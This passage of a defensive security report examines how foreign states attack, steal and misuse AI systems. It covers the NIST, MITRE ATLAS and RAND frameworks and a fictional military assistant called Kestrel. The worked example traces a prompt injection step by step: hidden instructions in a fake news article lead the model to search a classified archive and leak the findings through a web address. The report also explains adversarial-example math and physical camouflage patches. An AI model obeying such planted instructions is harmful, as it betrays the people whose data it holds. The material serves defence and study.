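# How foreign states attack, copy and misuse US and allied AI systems, and how those systems are defended

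## What can a foreign state do to another country's AI system?

AI security is the practice of protecting AI systems from people who want to feed them deceptive inputs, corrupt their training, copy them or shut them down. Some of those people work for foreign governments. The United States and its allies use AI to sort intelligence, write software and identify military targets, and a handful of American companies own most of the strongest general-purpose models (frontier models). A rival state may want to make these systems fail at a critical moment, copy them, or use them for its own purposes.

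Official concern about foreign threats to AI systems is recent. In September 2023 General Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that the agency would open an AI Security Center. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. Nakasone warned that adversaries would try to "co-opt our advances in AI and corrupt our application of it" (Clark, 2023, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*). He expected that they "will begin to explore and exploit vulnerabilities" in US and allied systems, according to *NSA to stand up AI security center* (Washington Technology, 2023). By December 2026 the agency was describing a current threat, telling Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the AI companies'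 "models, research, and people". The NSA was also rebutting reports that it was slowing the industry down. In the passages Lotz quotes, it names no country or incident, so readers cannot check its assessment against any particular operation.

The center has since changed its name for a reason unrelated to security. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in the executive branch's letters, websites, reports and policy papers. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The new term keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals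 set by humans, and can include a simple spam filter. Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found the State and Energy departments using both "SI" and "AI" on the same pages. So when the NSA writes of "SI vulnerabilities" on the center's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, it means weaknesses in ordinary, current AI systems.

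### The parts of an AI system

An AI system is a chain of parts. Consider, for example, a defence ministry's office assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the ministry's archive and drafts replies. The first part is the training data, which is the text, images or other records the model learns from. For a language model, this includes a large part of the public web, where anyone can publish, including a foreign propaganda office. During training, a program feeds the model this data piece by piece, each time slightly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The finished weights are a set of files. They are an unusually compact target for theft because the computing needed to produce them is very expensive, but anyone with a copy can run the model.

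Once the ministry switches the assistant on, it receives the clerks' questions and every letter and attachment that outsiders send, so a hostile state can put material in front of the model by sending an email. If the ministry also lets the assistant send mail or change files, the assistant becomes an agent, a model that takes actions through tools. Anyone who gains influence over the model then gains some of those powers. The assistant runs on hardware, usually chips in a data centre that needs a lot of power and cooling. People design, train and maintain every part of the system, and a foreign service may find it easier to recruit one of them than to break through a firewall. Security officers call such a person an insider, someone with legitimate access who uses it for someone else.

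The NSA's slightly different list of what needs protection consists of the training data, the software frameworks for training, the models, their abilities, and the routines engineers use to develop and run them. The agency presents AI security as an extension of secure software development, and the list looks like one a software engineer would write. It leaves out the staff, whom the agency's December statement included alongside the models and the research.

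### Two moments of attack

A hostile state can interfere with a model during training or after deployment, and these attacks require different kinds of access and different amounts of patience.

Attackers usually interfere with a model's learning through data poisoning, which means planting material in the data the model learns from or looks up in order to change its behaviour. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computers, only to a source that the victim will later collect. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the model still passes its ordinary tests. Poisoning can happen while developers gather the data, clean it or train the model, and it generally works best during training, according to Fatima's *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for policymakers. The attacker can't be sure the poisoning will work, because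 months may pass between planting the material and the model's release, and the developer may filter the material out in the meantime.

An attacker sees results sooner when the target is a finished model. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters what the model sees or reads so that it gives a wrong answer. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Neither attack changes the model's weights, so the harm generally lasts only as long as the altered input is in use, but the attacker can watch the result and try again. Fatima describes how an outsider with only a customer's access can also send a model many queries and study the replies, either to rebuild what the model does (model extraction) or to infer things about its training data (model inversion).

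What an attacker can do to a model depends on how much of it they can see. An attack is called white-box when the attacker has the model's weights and design, and black-box when they have only its inputs and outputs. Fatima treats full access to a commercial model as unrealistic, which is a fair starting assumption for a model that a company holds closely. The assumption fails for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and for any other model once somebody steals it.

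Learning and use are not completely separate either. Developers keep training models after release, sometimes on records of how customers used them. The ministry's assistant searches an archive every day, and if someone slips a false document into that archive, the assistant can give wrong answers without any further training.

These weaknesses also tend to last. Programmers can normally fix a flaw in ordinary software by correcting a faulty line of code, but a model's behaviour is spread across billions of weights, with no such line to correct. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns in a primer that engineers often cannot patch machine-learning flaws as they patch traditional software. It adds that some attacks require little or no access to the victim's network, so the victim has little chance to notice them. Developers can retrain the model or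 put filters around it, which makes an attack harder but does not show that the underlying weakness is gone.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security has traditionally sorted harm by what the victim loses, and CSET and the NSA both carry the scheme over to AI.

Confidentiality means keeping secret information from outsiders. If a military hospital trains a diagnostic model on its patients' records, an outsider who questions the model for long enough may be able to reconstruct features of those records without seeing the files. Stealing a copy of the model's weights also breaches confidentiality.

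Integrity means that the system does what it ought to do. A model that screens a ministry's attachments for malicious software loses integrity when an attacker changes a few bytes of a harmful file and the model classifies the file as safe. The service is still running and has leaked nothing, but it gives a wrong result that the attacker chose.

Availability means that the system works when people need it. A unit that relies on machine translation to question prisoners loses that service if an enemy floods it with requests or cuts power to its data centre.

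In 2023 Nakasone defined AI security more simply, as protecting systems "from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". "Learning" and "doing" concern integrity, at the two moments of attack described above, and "revealing" concerns confidentiality. His definition leaves out availability, which the NSA includes in the longer definition on its web page. The omission is understandable, since a power cut affects an AI system in much the same way as any other computer, but it means the definition doesn't cover everything an enemy might do.

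### Attacking a system, taking it and using it

News reports of foreign states "attacking American AI" run together acts that have different victims and different remedies.

Attacking a system, in the strict sense, means making it misbehave or stop working. This harms the people who rely on it, such as an analyst who receives a false report or a soldier who cannot get a translation. The remedy is to design the system with safeguards, such as backup components and a human who checks the output before anything irreversible happens.

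A foreign state can steal a copy of another country's AI model, or the know-how to build one. The owner still has the model, but the owner's country loses its lead. The state can break into the company's network to take the model's weights, or it can work through insiders. US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets. A rival can also train its own model on another model's outputs without breaking in. This is called distillation, and it is unauthorised when the other model's owner forbids it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that unauthorised distillation campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

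A foreign state can also use the model as a customer. An operative opens an account, pays for it and asks the model to help with hostile work against somebody else, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had run through its model Claude in 2025. The model's weights stay where they are and its servers keep running. In the simplest case, the model does what its makers built it to do, for a customer they would have refused had they known who he was. Protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability is of little help here, because all three can be intact at the AI company while the customer breaks into a third party's systems. It helps more to know who the customers are and what they are asking for.

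Real operations can combine these acts. Distillation uses a customer's access to produce something close to a copy of the model, which is one reason Washington and Beijing disagree about whether it is theft, an attack or normal business. An enemy who steals a model can also test inputs on the copy in private until he finds one that causes the original to make an error. But a defence against one act may do nothing about another. Perfect security for the weights would not keep a poisoned web page out of the training data, and a model that nobody can trick into an error is, if anything, more useful to a spy who has access as a subscriber.

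### When is it the state?

Governments are involved in hostile operations to different degrees. An operation is state-run when the government's own officers carry it out, for instance in a military hacking unit. It is state-backed when somebody else carries it out with the government's support, and state-tolerated when the government knows of it and lets it happen. *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012) describes attacks that governments ignore, encourage, support or conduct. Healey's full scale is finer and runs from "state-prohibited" to "state-integrated", as TaoSecurity's *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012) notes. In the state-prohibited case, the government may be trying to stop the hackers on its territory.

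A state must be fairly closely involved in an operation before the law holds it responsible. *State responsibility*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, sets out the rules. A state is responsible for what its own organs do. It is responsible for a private group's act only if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or effective control, or if the state later adopts the act as its own. Effective control is a demanding test. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that American money, arms and training for the contra rebels did not in themselves make the United States responsible for the rebels' acts. By that standard, a state is not responsible for some of the operations it backs, and certainly not for those it merely tolerates, though tolerating them may breach its other duties.

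According to *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, the most advanced states can now identify the machines behind an intrusion without much trouble, but finding the person, organisation or state that is legally responsible remains hard. *Honing Cyber Attribution* examines how some governments exploit this difficulty by delegating attacks to outsiders to hide their own involvement.

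In September 2026, three US agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese firms of copying American models on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The accusation, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), implies that the Chinese state probably tolerated the copying, but doesn't claim that Beijing ordered it. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

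China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is still a serious reason for suspicion. It obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese company that receives a request has little room to refuse. But the law is not evidence that the state made a request, and a company short of money and chips has commercial reasons to copy a better model. Similarly, the NSA says openly that it collaborates with American AI companies, but few people in Washington would accept that this makes everything those companies do an act of the US government.

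### Who does the defending

Most of the government defenders belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

- The NSA, through its AI Security Center (now the Super Intelligence Security Center), looks after AI in national security systems and in the companies that supply the armed forces. It also has a key role in the US government's voluntary programme for testing new models, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported.
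- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian government departments and the operators of services such as power and water to protect their networks.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates espionage and the theft of trade secrets inside the United States.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests American and foreign models. Under its new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include checking adversaries' systems for backdoors.
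- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, advises government and business, and has published guidelines on secure AI development jointly with CISA.
- The Australian Cyber Security Centre does similar work within the Australian Signals Directorate.
- The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security belongs to Canada's signals-intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment.
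- New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre sits inside the Government Communications Security Bureau.
- The AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold the weights of their closed models, hire the staff and decide which customers to cut off.

The companies do much of the daily defensive work and are the first to see suspicious queries. CAISI's arrangements with developers are voluntary, as is the testing programme in which the NSA takes part, so how much the government learns about an unreleased model depends largely on what its owner agrees to show.

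## How do security agencies model the attacker?

Security planners begin with a threat model, a statement of who might attack a system, what they want, what access and resources they have, and what they could do. No ministry or company can protect every part of an AI system against everyone, so planners need a way to choose which parts to defend and against whom. Most borrow from published frameworks. The US standards agency NIST has classified the attacks that researchers know how to carry out on machine-learning models. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, catalogues the steps that intruders take. RAND, an American research institute, has estimated how much money, staff and time different attackers can commit. Planners get the names of likely attackers from their governments' threat assessments.

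### NIST's classification of attacks

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), describes an attack by five features: the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

NIST distinguishes predictive AI systems, which label or forecast things, from generative ones, which produce text or pictures. An attack can come during training or deployment. The attacker's goal may be to break a system's availability, integrity or confidentiality (which NIST calls privacy) or, for generative systems only, to misuse it. NIST defines misuse as getting round the technical restrictions an owner has placed on a model, for instance by wording a request so that the model no longer refuses it. A spy who gets help from a model through innocent-looking requests, without getting round any restriction,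 has misused it in the everyday sense but has not attacked it in NIST's terms.

The part on access is probably the most useful to a defender, because it links each attack to what the attacker must control. Against a predictive system, an attacker may control some of the training data, its labels, the model's weights, the source code, or the inputs to the finished model, or may only be able to send queries. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add control of a resource, such as a web page that the model will read while it works. A backdoor attack normally requires control of both the training data, to plant the trigger, and the model's inputs, to present the trigger later. A ministry can block the usual form of this attack by denying its adversary either kind of access.

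An attacker's knowledge of a model ranges from white-box to black-box, with "grey-box" cases in between, such as knowing the model's design but not its weights. Researchers often test defences against a white-box attacker because this is the worst case. The assumption is very cautious for most businesses but realistic for a defence ministry that uses an open-weight model.

The taxonomy helps people check that they haven't forgotten a type of attack, and it gives engineers in different organisations the same terms. It leaves out ordinary hacking of the computers a model runs on, which older cybersecurity guides cover. It has only a short passage on agents, where Vassilev and colleagues say that security research is at an early stage. They chose not to address how an organisation should decide what to build or use given these attacks, or how much risk it should accept.

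### MITRE's catalogue of techniques

A real intrusion usually involves more than a single attack of the kind NIST defines. The intruder researches the target, prepares tools, gets in, looks around and then steals something or does damage. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a public catalogue organised around that sequence. Its columns are "tactics", meaning the intruder's aim at each step, such as reconnaissance or initial access, and each column lists the techniques that serve that aim. Intruders can skip steps or return to earlier ones.

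MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, and many of the tactics are the same. Two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers ways to reach the model, from buying a subscription to stealing the weights. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparations aimed at a particular model, such as training a substitute model to rehearse on. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counted 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques in the May 2026 release.

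Defenders use the sequence to look for places to interrupt an attack. If they can't stop a model from obeying a hidden instruction, they may still be able to stop it from sending anything out afterwards. Red teams, who test a system by attacking it with the owner's permission, use the catalogue as a checklist.

According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, the catalogue grew from 66 techniques in October 2025 to 84 a month later. At least some of the growth came from changes in how MITRE maintains it. MITRE (2026) reports that it has moved to monthly releases and that a project to improve the catalogue, with particular attention to agents and language models, contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Vectra AI, which sells security products, takes the growth as a sign that threats are evolving faster, but it could also reflect more people documenting attacks.

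### RAND's attacker tiers

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five tiers of attacker so that planners can distinguish a student from an intelligence service, which they can't do from a list of techniques alone. Each tier has a rough upper limit on what the attacker spends on one operation.

| Tier | Attacker | Staff | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
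| 1 | Amateurs | One person with general security skills | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person with general security skills | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state services on a standard operation | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | The strongest states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

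The tiers differ in capabilities as well as money. A tier 3 attacker has either substantial hacking infrastructure or existing access to the victim, but not both. A tier 4 attacker can also draw on state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications. A tier 5 attacker also has access that a government has built up over decades. Teams at the top two tiers include spy handlers and people who can break into buildings, as well as hackers.

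The tiers rate operations, so a country does not have a fixed tier. The same intelligence service may run dozens of tier 4 operations in a year and reserve tier 5 for a few targets. A defender therefore has to judge how much a particular state wants the system being defended, which is harder than judging how capable the state is.

RAND pairs each tier with a security level meant to stop attackers in that tier. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later applied the same tiers to the know-how behind AI models, which is harder to protect than a file of weights because someone can reveal part of it in a short conversation.

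RAND designed the tiers around theft, and they are a poor fit for attacks that depend more on what the attacker physically controls than on its budget. For example, an army can use a cheap cover to hide a missile launcher from an image-recognition model. A skilled criminal group with a million dollars cannot carry out that attack, because it has no launcher and no territory.

### What governments say about AI as a target

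The *Annual Threat Assessment* (U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026) names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as cyber threats. It ranks China as the most active and persistent threat to American government, private and infrastructure networks, and calls Russia a persistent and advanced one. Iran's hackers have succeeded against poorly defended targets, such as Albania. North Korea places IT workers with false credentials in foreign companies, and the agencies warn that its growing use of insiders threatens even well-defended organisations.

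Neither the section on cyber threats nor the one on AI describes AI systems as targets. The AI section is about competition, and identifies China as the most capable rival, one that aims to overtake the United States by 2030. The closest thing to a warning is a general remark that technologies such as AI and quantum computing bring new security risks, which need attention from the outset. Nine months later the NSA, part of the same Intelligence Community, said that foreign services were actively targeting AI companies.

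The omission is weak evidence that the agencies were unconcerned in March. The assessment is a short public document about the most direct threats of the coming year, and the agencies give policymakers more in classified briefings. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that it understates cyber risks generally. Still, people defending AI systems can use the main public American assessment to identify the likely attackers, but not to learn about those attackers' interest in AI models.

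*Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in May 2025, names no states as attackers. It judges that the spread of AI through British technology "almost certainly" gives adversaries a larger attack surface, meaning more points at which they could get in. The NCSC was particularly concerned about critical infrastructure. It judged that attackers could already use prompt injection, software flaws and attacks through suppliers to get into the wider network through an AI system.

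RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned about Russia, China and Iran in a 2026 lecture. He said that the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May, and that it believed about 75% had links to states. The figure covers cyber incidents of every kind, so it doesn't show how often anyone attacks Britain's AI.

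Most of what the NCSC has published on AI and hacking concerns attackers who use AI. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its latest annual review, says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. A newer NCSC assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, forecasts AI-enabled threats up to 2028.

Ireland, which is outside the Five Eyes, has published a fuller account of AI as a target. The Irish National Cyber Security Centre's *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) is a guide for public bodies that want to deploy AI. It divides attackers into state-aligned and non-state groups and lists what they might target, including citizens' data, classified EU and NATO material, and AI models, agents and suppliers. It advises every organisation to list its own assets and likely threats before deploying AI.

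### A worked example

Kestrel is a fictional AI assistant shared by two allied defence ministries. An image model sorts incoming satellite pictures into urgent, routine and discard piles. A language model then drafts a report on each urgent picture. For background, it searches an archive that holds both ministries' intelligence reports and fetches news articles from the public web. Analysts in both capitals read the drafts, but nobody normally looks at the discard pile. A contractor trained the image model and adapted an open-weight language model for the drafting.

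The obvious assets are the pictures and the archive, which includes reports that each ministry keeps from the other. The list of places the satellites watch is also valuable, because an enemy could use it to work out where the allies are not looking. A copy of the image model would let an enemy test camouflage in private. Kestrel's login credentials open the archive. The last asset is the analysts' working routine, because an enemy who can influence the drafts can influence what two governments believe.

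**Entry points.** NIST's terms for access help to find them.

| Entry point | Who can reach it | Type of access |
|---|---|---|
| The scene on the ground | Any army under the satellite's path | Control of inputs |
| News articles that Kestrel fetches | Anyone who can publish online | Control of a resource |
| Training pictures and their labels | The contractor's staff and data suppliers | Control of training data |
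| The open-weight language model | Its developer, or anyone who tampers with the copy | Control of the model |
| User accounts in either ministry | Insiders, or anyone who steals a password | Query access |
| Networks, servers and power | Hackers and saboteurs | Outside NIST's taxonomy |

Russia and China are the most plausible attackers, given the US assessment and the value of the target. The ministries should assume tier 4 operations from both, and tier 5 if either state were preparing for a war in which these satellites mattered. North Korea's record of placing IT workers who use false identities makes the contractor a concern. Iran might try whichever ministry is less well defended. Amateurs and criminals could reach the web articles, though few would know that Kestrel exists.

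ATLAS helps show how one of these attackers might proceed. An officer in a hostile service reads procurement notices and learns that Kestrel consults news articles (reconnaissance). He sets up a plausible news site and hides instructions in an article about a naval base (resource development). Kestrel fetches the article while drafting a report on that base (initial access), and the language model follows the hidden instructions (execution). It searches the archive for everything about the base (collection), then requests a web address on the officer's server that contains the findings (exfiltration), so he never has to break through a firewall. The ministries can't prevent him from publishing an article, but they can interrupt several of the later steps.

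Defenders could reasonably decide which weaknesses to fix first by weighing how many attackers could exploit each one, how much damage an attack would cause, whether anyone would notice it, and how much the repair would cost.

1. *Hidden instructions in web articles.* This attack is within reach of a single person with a small budget, and it exposes both ministries' archives at once. Vassilev and colleagues report that current defences against prompt injection don't give full protection, and that designers may have to assume such attacks will happen. They mention using several models with different permissions. In Kestrel's case, one model could read the web and pass on a short summary, while a second model, with no access to the internet, searches the archive. The summary could still carry a hidden instruction or a falsehood, but the second model would have no direct way to send secrets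 out.

2. *A stolen or misused account.* This is ordinary espionage, and the named states are practised at it. Kestrel makes it worse. A spy with one clerk's password once had to hunt through folders, and now he can ask the assistant to find and summarise everything on a subject. The shared system is also only as safe as the weaker ministry. The repair is to let Kestrel see only what the person asking is entitled to see, and to keep a record of what each user asks.

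3. *An important picture in the discard pile.* An enemy might achieve this with camouflage or by tampering with the training pictures. An analyst who reads a false alarm can correct it, but nobody is there to correct a wrongly discarded picture. The ministries can have people check a random sample. If they check 5% of the pile, they have only a 5% chance of seeing any one picture. But an enemy who wants to hide a missile battery for two months may have to fool the model on 60 separate passes. The chance that at least one of those pictures lands in the sample is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The analyst must still be able to see what the model missed.

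Another advantage of random checks is that they work whether the cause is camouflage, a backdoor or an honest error. Vassilev and colleagues warn that systems combining several kinds of data are not necessarily harder to fool, so the ministries cannot assume that Kestrel's news articles would expose a doctored picture without these checks.

Defending against the other attacks is somewhat less urgent. Stealing the image model would take more effort and would hurt the ministries only indirectly. If somebody cuts the power, analysts can go back to sorting pictures by hand, though slowly. A backdoor in the language model is more worrying because testing may not reveal it. It would move into the top three if the ministries couldn't establish where their copy of the model came from.

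The list of entry points and the words to describe them came from the frameworks, but the ranking is a judgement based on assumptions about what Kestrel's enemies want, and another team could defend a different order.

### The missing probabilities

All the frameworks share that weakness. The chance that an attack succeeds in a given year depends on how likely someone is to try it and how likely the attempt is to work. NIST's taxonomy gives neither likelihood. ATLAS shows that someone has used a technique, in a real attack or a test, but not how often.

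RAND has gone further than the others. Its study identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and estimated how feasible each would be for each category of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. A planner can use these estimates to judge whether a tier 4 attacker would probably succeed, but not whether one will attack.

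British intelligence analysts use an official scale that assigns numbers to phrases about likelihood. When the NCSC writes "almost certainly", it means a likelihood of roughly 95% or more. It uses the phrase for its judgement that AI gives adversaries a larger attack surface, which is close to true by definition, since any new connected system adds places to attack. It also uses the phrase for a real forecast that attackers will exploit AI technology connected to organisations' systems and data. But that forecast covers attackers in general, so it doesn't give planners the likelihood that a particular state will attack a particular kind of AI system.

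More reliable numbers would require more complete records of attacks. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 research papers on attacking and defending machine learning, posted between 2021 and July 2024. Vectra AI counted only 42 case studies in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue in November 2025, and some of those are researchers' exercises. MITRE says the catalogue draws on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations.

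The small number of cases might mean that attacks are rare, or that victims don't notice them or don't report them. There are reasons to think that both of these failures happen. NCSC-IE surveyed Irish public bodies and found that few had any monitoring specific to AI. Vassilev and colleagues explain that detecting a doctored input is about as hard as building a model that the input can't fool. Intelligence services, whose systems are the most likely targets of other states, have good reasons to keep their failures secret. So nobody outside government can safely infer much from the low count about how common attacks are.

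Even with complete records, the frequency of past attacks would be an imperfect guide to future ones, because a foreign intelligence service picks its targets deliberately and may hold back a method that works until a crisis makes it worth revealing. A burglar alarm company can learn more from last year's burglaries, because burglars as a group change slowly.

The frameworks also don't fit well with how security teams usually work, which is to go through a list of flaws and cross off each one once it is patched. Many flaws in models have no patch, and theoretical work suggests this will continue. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Training can make that prompt harder to find, perhaps too hard for a tier 2 attacker, but it doesn't fully remove the flaw.

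Defenders have a good answer to part of this criticism, which is that they can't wait for the incidents that would supply the probabilities. The Five Eyes warned in June 2026 that AI would transform hacking within months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November Horne warned of a possible surge in attacks on Britain, even though experts had not yet seen exploitation rise. His evidence was that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, which suggested that attackers would soon find more too. CSET has similarly forecast that states will target each other's machine-learning systems, because as armed forces rely more on these systems, their rivals gain more by making the systems fail.

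The lack of patches strengthens the case for early planning. If Kestrel's designers give the drafting model access to both the archive and the open web, no later update will reliably make that combination safe, and rebuilding the system after analysts depend on it will be expensive. But the two ministries must still choose which of a hundred techniques to spend money defending against. Until governments publish more about what has happened to their AI systems, the ministries will have to base that choice largely on the attacker's incentives and the cost of the repair.

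## Can an enemy fool a military recognition system in the field?

An army can try to hide a missile launcher from Kestrel's image model by changing how the launcher looks from above, without hacking into a computer. Researchers can easily fool an undefended recognition model by editing the digital picture, and they have had a fair amount of success with printed patterns filmed from a few dozen metres up. There is much less evidence from real wars. Russia has laid tyres on its bombers and painted stripes on its trucks, probably to confuse recognition software, but there seems to be no public count of the strikes that failed as a result.

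### How small changes add up

A recognition model receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 values. The model uses these values to calculate a score for each possible label, such as "truck".

To decide how to adjust the weights, a training program works out how the model's error, L, would change if each weight changed slightly. An attacker can run the same calculation on the picture and leave the weights alone. He works out how L would change if each of the 150,528 values rose slightly (this list of slopes is the gradient, ∇L), and then moves every value a small step, ε, in whichever direction makes the error larger:

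x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus sign of each slope. Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, credit Goodfellow and colleagues with one of the founding formulations of the idea.

Invisible changes to an image can matter so much because their effects add up. Suppose a simple model multiplies each value in the image by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record is 1/255, which nobody would notice. Changing one value by that much moves the score by about 0.00004. An attacker chooses whether to raise or lower each value so that every change moves the score in the same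 direction. Changing all 150,528 values this way moves it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. If the score is on the log-odds scale that many classifiers use, a fall of 5.9 takes the model from 95% confidence that the image shows a truck to about 5%. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.015, because most of the changes would cancel out.

Real models are not linear, but many behave almost linearly over such short distances. An attacker can also take several small steps and recalculate the slopes after each one. Calculating the slopes exactly requires the model's weights. An attacker without them can train a substitute model, alter the picture to fool that, and then use the same picture against the original. This often works to some extent.

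### From pixels to printed patches

This method requires control of every pixel after the camera has recorded it. An enemy with that much control over an allied satellite's data could simply erase the launcher. In the field he normally controls only the scene, so he has to put a pattern, called an adversarial patch, on or near the object. The patch fills only part of the picture, but it can change that part as much and as visibly as he likes.

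Woo and Lee, at Incheon National University in South Korea, made patches to hide cars from an aerial detector. Their program pasted a pattern into aerial pictures and repeatedly adjusted it to lower the detector's highest "objectness" score, which is its confidence that an object is present. It penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. It also randomly resized, rotated and brightened the pattern so that the result wouldn't depend on a single view.

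These precautions are necessary because a camera never records the pattern exactly as the computer designed it. A camera angled 30 degrees below the horizontal records a pattern on a flat roof squashed to half its depth. Doubling the distance cuts the number of pixels covering the pattern to a quarter. In a satellite picture where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a poster of one square metre fills about 11 pixels, too few to show much detail. Glare, haze and rain wash out the colours.

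Woo and Lee first tested their patches by inserting them digitally into pictures. They compared a sheet on the car's roof, three strips around the car, and two strips beside it. They also tried random patterns in the same positions. Without a patch, the detector scored 56.2 out of 100 on an accuracy measure that reflects both missed cars and false alarms.

| Position of the patch | Fall in objectness, optimised pattern | Fall in objectness, random pattern | Accuracy, optimised pattern | Accuracy, random pattern |
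|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 73% | 29% | 6.0 | 20.0 |
| Three strips around the car | 86% | 21% | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Two strips beside the car | 67% | 16% | 10.9 | 39.7 |

Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns caused most of the drop in the detector's performance, rather than the covering of the car alone. That holds for objectness, but the random sheet on the roof cut the detector's accuracy by 36 points, compared with 50 for the optimised one. An army with no machine-learning experts could have got most of that loss of accuracy from any busy pattern of the right size.

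They then printed the patches on coated paper, with the roof sheet about the size of an A0 poster, and filmed three cars. From about 40 metres up, the roof sheet cut the car's average objectness to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, in sun and in shade, parked and moving. The strips around the car, which had been the most effective design in computer tests, cut it to 43% in one test and 75% in another. Woo and Lee attribute the difference to the roof sheet being more consistently visible. The roof sheet's results varied more when filmed from a drone at about 60 metres in a car park, including 21% in one shaded test and 75% in one sunny test.

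Bad weather may not help the defender much. When Woo and Lee added simulated rain, fog, snow and lighting changes to the digital pictures, the strips around the car still cut objectness by 78%. The simulated weather did more harm to the detector than to the attack, and the detector's accuracy on cars without patches fell from 56.2 to 34.2.

A lower score doesn't always hide a vehicle. If a detector normally gives a truck a score of 0.9 and a patch cuts that to 0.3, an operator who has set the alarm threshold at 0.5 will miss the truck, while one who has set it at 0.25 will find it but also get many more false alarms. Woo and Lee also had full knowledge of the detector, an older design called YOLOv3, so their results are closer to an upper limit than to what a foreign army could expect against a secret model.

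Other recent physical tests were less like battlefield conditions. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes patterns optimised for whole vehicles. The researchers used a driving simulator and then printed the patterns on 1:24 scale cars. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used a projector and 180-millimetre models, and reports that every test picture fooled the detector. But there were few pictures, and the detector counted a vehicle only if its confidence reached about 0.8. For some patterns the paper reports only that confidence stayed below 0.71, so a lower threshold might have caught some of those vehicles. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing meant to hide people from drones. Its designers tested it on eight detectors and tried to make the pattern blend in, because soldiers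 also need to avoid being seen by people.

### DARPA's programmes

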